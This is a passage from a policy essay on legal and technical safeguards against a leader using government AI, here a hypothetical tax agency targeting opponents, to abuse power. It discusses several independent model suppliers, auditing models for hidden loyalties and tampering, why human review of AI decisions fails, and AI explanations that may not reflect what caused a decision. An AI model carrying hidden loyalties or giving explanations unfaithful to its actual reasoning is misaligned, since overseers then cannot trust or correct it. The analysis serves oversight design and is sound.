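Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The White House budget office took a step in this direction in April 2025, when it told civilian agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. However, those rules aim mainly to make switching suppliers easy, which would also help a president get rid of a supplier whose AI had refused an order. To divide power, the law would have to make it easy to replace a supplier that performs badly but hard to replace one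 whose AI has just refused an order. A president could claim that the refusal was bad performance, so an outside body would need to check the reason for replacing the supplier.

Having several suppliers helps less if their models share a hidden flaw. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make each model misbehave, and that auditors check the model, its training data and its training code for hidden loyalties. It also says security at AI companies should be strong enough to stop their own senior executives from tampering with models.

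Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Similarly, no American missile officer can launch a nuclear missile alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so that rule doesn't protect against a rogue president. A limit on military AI would have the same gap if every commander still had to obey one person.

A tax agency could divide control of audits, property seizures and armed criminal investigators among separate offices, each with AI that accepts orders only from that office. The president could try to get around this by putting one loyal person in charge of all of them. Double appointments are legal and often innocent. In October 2025 the US treasury secretary, who was also acting tax commissioner, gave the head of the Social Security agency a second job as chief executive of the tax agency. A law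 that divides command therefore also needs to prevent anyone from holding more than one of these posts, even temporarily.

### AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

An auditor with good AI could discover the president's order even if nobody had kept a record of it. The agency normally audits 0.5% of taxpayers a year, so we would expect it to audit two or three of the 500 opponents. If it audits 40, chance is not a believable explanation. Wealthy donors may have complicated returns that deserve more attention, so the auditor would have to compare the donors with similar taxpayers who gave nothing. People would take a long time to do this for 10 million returns, but AI could do it quickly.

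Legislatures have begun to use AI, though mostly for simpler work. The French government built a model that helps parliament deal with amendments, and 20% of staff in US state legislatures reported using AI by the end of 2024, according to an essay on Schneier on Security. The essay warns that legislators could lose power if they use AI mainly to write down what party leaders or interest groups want. It also opposes letting one large technology company's product become dominant in the courts. If the tax agency, the auditor and the judge all used the same model, they might all overlook the same abuse.

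An auditor needs access to the data before AI can help. Tax records are secret in most countries, so a law would have to give the auditor access, and a president could still obstruct that access or dismiss the auditor. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside US agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. An auditor who works for the legislature is safer from dismissal but still depends on the executive for records.

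Somebody also has to act on what the auditor finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a field test in which AI identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the results. A law could avoid this by suspending any group of audits that the auditor reports as politically biased until a court has examined them.

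### Does human review work?

Laws can also reserve certain posts for humans and require human approval for certain decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI it classes as high-risk, but the EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). US agencies must already provide oversight for high-impact AI, unless they grant themselves a waiver.

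The evidence on human review is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. It warned that requiring human review can make a bad system look safe, and proposed that agencies be required to show that the review works before they adopt the system. The behavior of the Polish clerks, who overruled fewer than 1 in 100 scores, is consistent with the paper's conclusion.

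Other research suggests that people are less deferential to algorithms. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no evidence that participants followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused a child-protection system to show staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault.

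The Pennsylvania staff had their own information because they had spoken to the callers and could look up the family's history. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has nothing to compare it with. Reviewers also need time. In the imaginary tax agency, an auditor who works 1,600 hours a year can spend 32 hours on each of 50 audits. If AI increases the number of audits to 5 million and the 1,000 auditors become reviewers, they would have about 19 minutes for each audit, and most people would start approving them unread.

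It would make more sense for people to review changes to the rules the AI uses to choose its targets. The president's disguised order would arrive as one such change, and a few officials could spend a week on it. They would see that the agency was suddenly targeting donors to a few charities, which a reviewer looking at a single audit would probably miss. People would still need to review individual cases when the agency wanted to do something drastic, such as seize a home.

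An agency can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this with their security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A tax agency could add 100 made-up unlawful audits to its reviewers' work each year and publish how many they caught. If they caught only 10, parliament would know that human approval had become a formality.

The president could respond by dismissing the reviewers, replacing them with loyalists or leaving the posts empty. The law could require the AI to keep following the old rules while the posts were vacant. But a hostile legislature could then prevent an elected president from changing tax enforcement at all by refusing to confirm any reviewers. A deadline for confirmation, after which a court would choose a temporary reviewer, would make this less likely.

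### Explanation, appeal and tools for citizens

If the order gets past everyone inside the government, the 500 opponents have to defend themselves. They can usually challenge a tax bill in court, but challenging the decision to audit them is much harder. The EU's AI Act provides a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but according to its preamble, the administrative work of tax authorities does not count as high-risk law enforcement. The right would therefore probably not cover an ordinary audit.

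*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that the legal standards for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume human officials. An AI system can write a convincing explanation for any audit, but it may not describe what caused the decision. Bullock and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what it does.

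A court could test an AI's decision in a way it can't test an official's. It could have the agency run its AI again without the information about charitable donations, but it can't make Johnnie Walters decide again without knowing who supports McGovern. If the AI no longer chose the same 500 people, that would be good evidence that their donations had affected the choice. The agency would need to keep a copy of the model and its data, and a president who expected a court challenge might have them deleted. A law could discourage this by requiring courts to assume that missing records would have hurt the government's case.

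Appeals would protect more people if a successful one helped everyone in the same position. In the Robodebt scheme, a tribunal member's ruling helped one claimant while the government kept pursuing the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could cancel government directives that come from AI henchmen, as American courts already do with unlawful agency decisions. With that power, a court that ruled for one taxpayer could end all 500 audits.

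Citizens could also use AI to find one another. An opponent of the president who receives an audit notice may think it is bad luck, but if 40 people let an AI tool compare their notices, the pattern might become obvious. Privacy technology could help even earlier, by making it harder to use the president's AI to identify the opposition's supporters. Bullock and colleagues describe systems that analyse encrypted data without revealing it. A tax agency that used one could check whether a donation qualified for tax relief without learning which charity received it.

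Other tools give people more say in what the government does. Schneier on Security mentions Make.org, which runs large online consultations in Europe, and Comhairle, a project that the Scottish Parliament funds to help more people take part in public discussion. Bullock and colleagues discuss a more radical idea, a "digital twin" that learns a citizen's views and votes for them on questions they have no time to study. They worry that the twins could misrepresent people, and that citizens who delegate their votes would lose the chance to take part in politics themselves. Whoever controlled the twins could also use them to steal an election.

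These tools are among the easiest safeguards for a leader to weaken. A government could ban them, threaten the companies that provide them or stop publishing data. The tools would also help tax cheats, because the AI that compares audit notices could work out what triggers an audit. Too much cheating would push the country towards the weak side of the corridor.

### The cost in speed and the risk of paralysis

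Safeguards slow governments down, but the delay matters much less in some areas than in others. A tax audit takes months, so a week spent reviewing the rules for choosing whom to audit hardly matters. An air defence system may have only minutes to respond, so people would have to review its rules in advance and examine its decisions afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to need AI agents to keep up with foreign rivals and to supervise AI in private companies. This is one reason they doubt that governments should ban AI agents from their work. They think law-following AI might prevent abuse with less loss of efficiency than a ban.

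Dividing control could also stop a government from doing things that voters want. Suppose five bodies review each order, and each independently vetoes half of unlawful orders but also mistakenly vetoes 5% of lawful ones. If one veto is enough to block an order, together they block about 97% of unlawful orders but also 23% of lawful ones, which would be hard to defend. If blocking an order takes two vetoes, they block 81% of unlawful orders and only about 2% of lawful ones.

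These figures would be much worse if the five bodies relied on the same AI, because the bodies would tend to make the same mistakes. The right number of vetoes also depends on the order. An improper audit does harm, but a court can stop it and order compensation, so requiring two vetoes might be reasonable. If an order would remove voters from the electoral roll just before an election, one veto should be enough to delay it until a court has ruled.

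A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but argues that one person could not remove some of them, such as technical limits built into a supplier's service. It also suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. Powerful people who don't know who will control the AI in ten years have a reason to support safeguards now, because a future president could target them.
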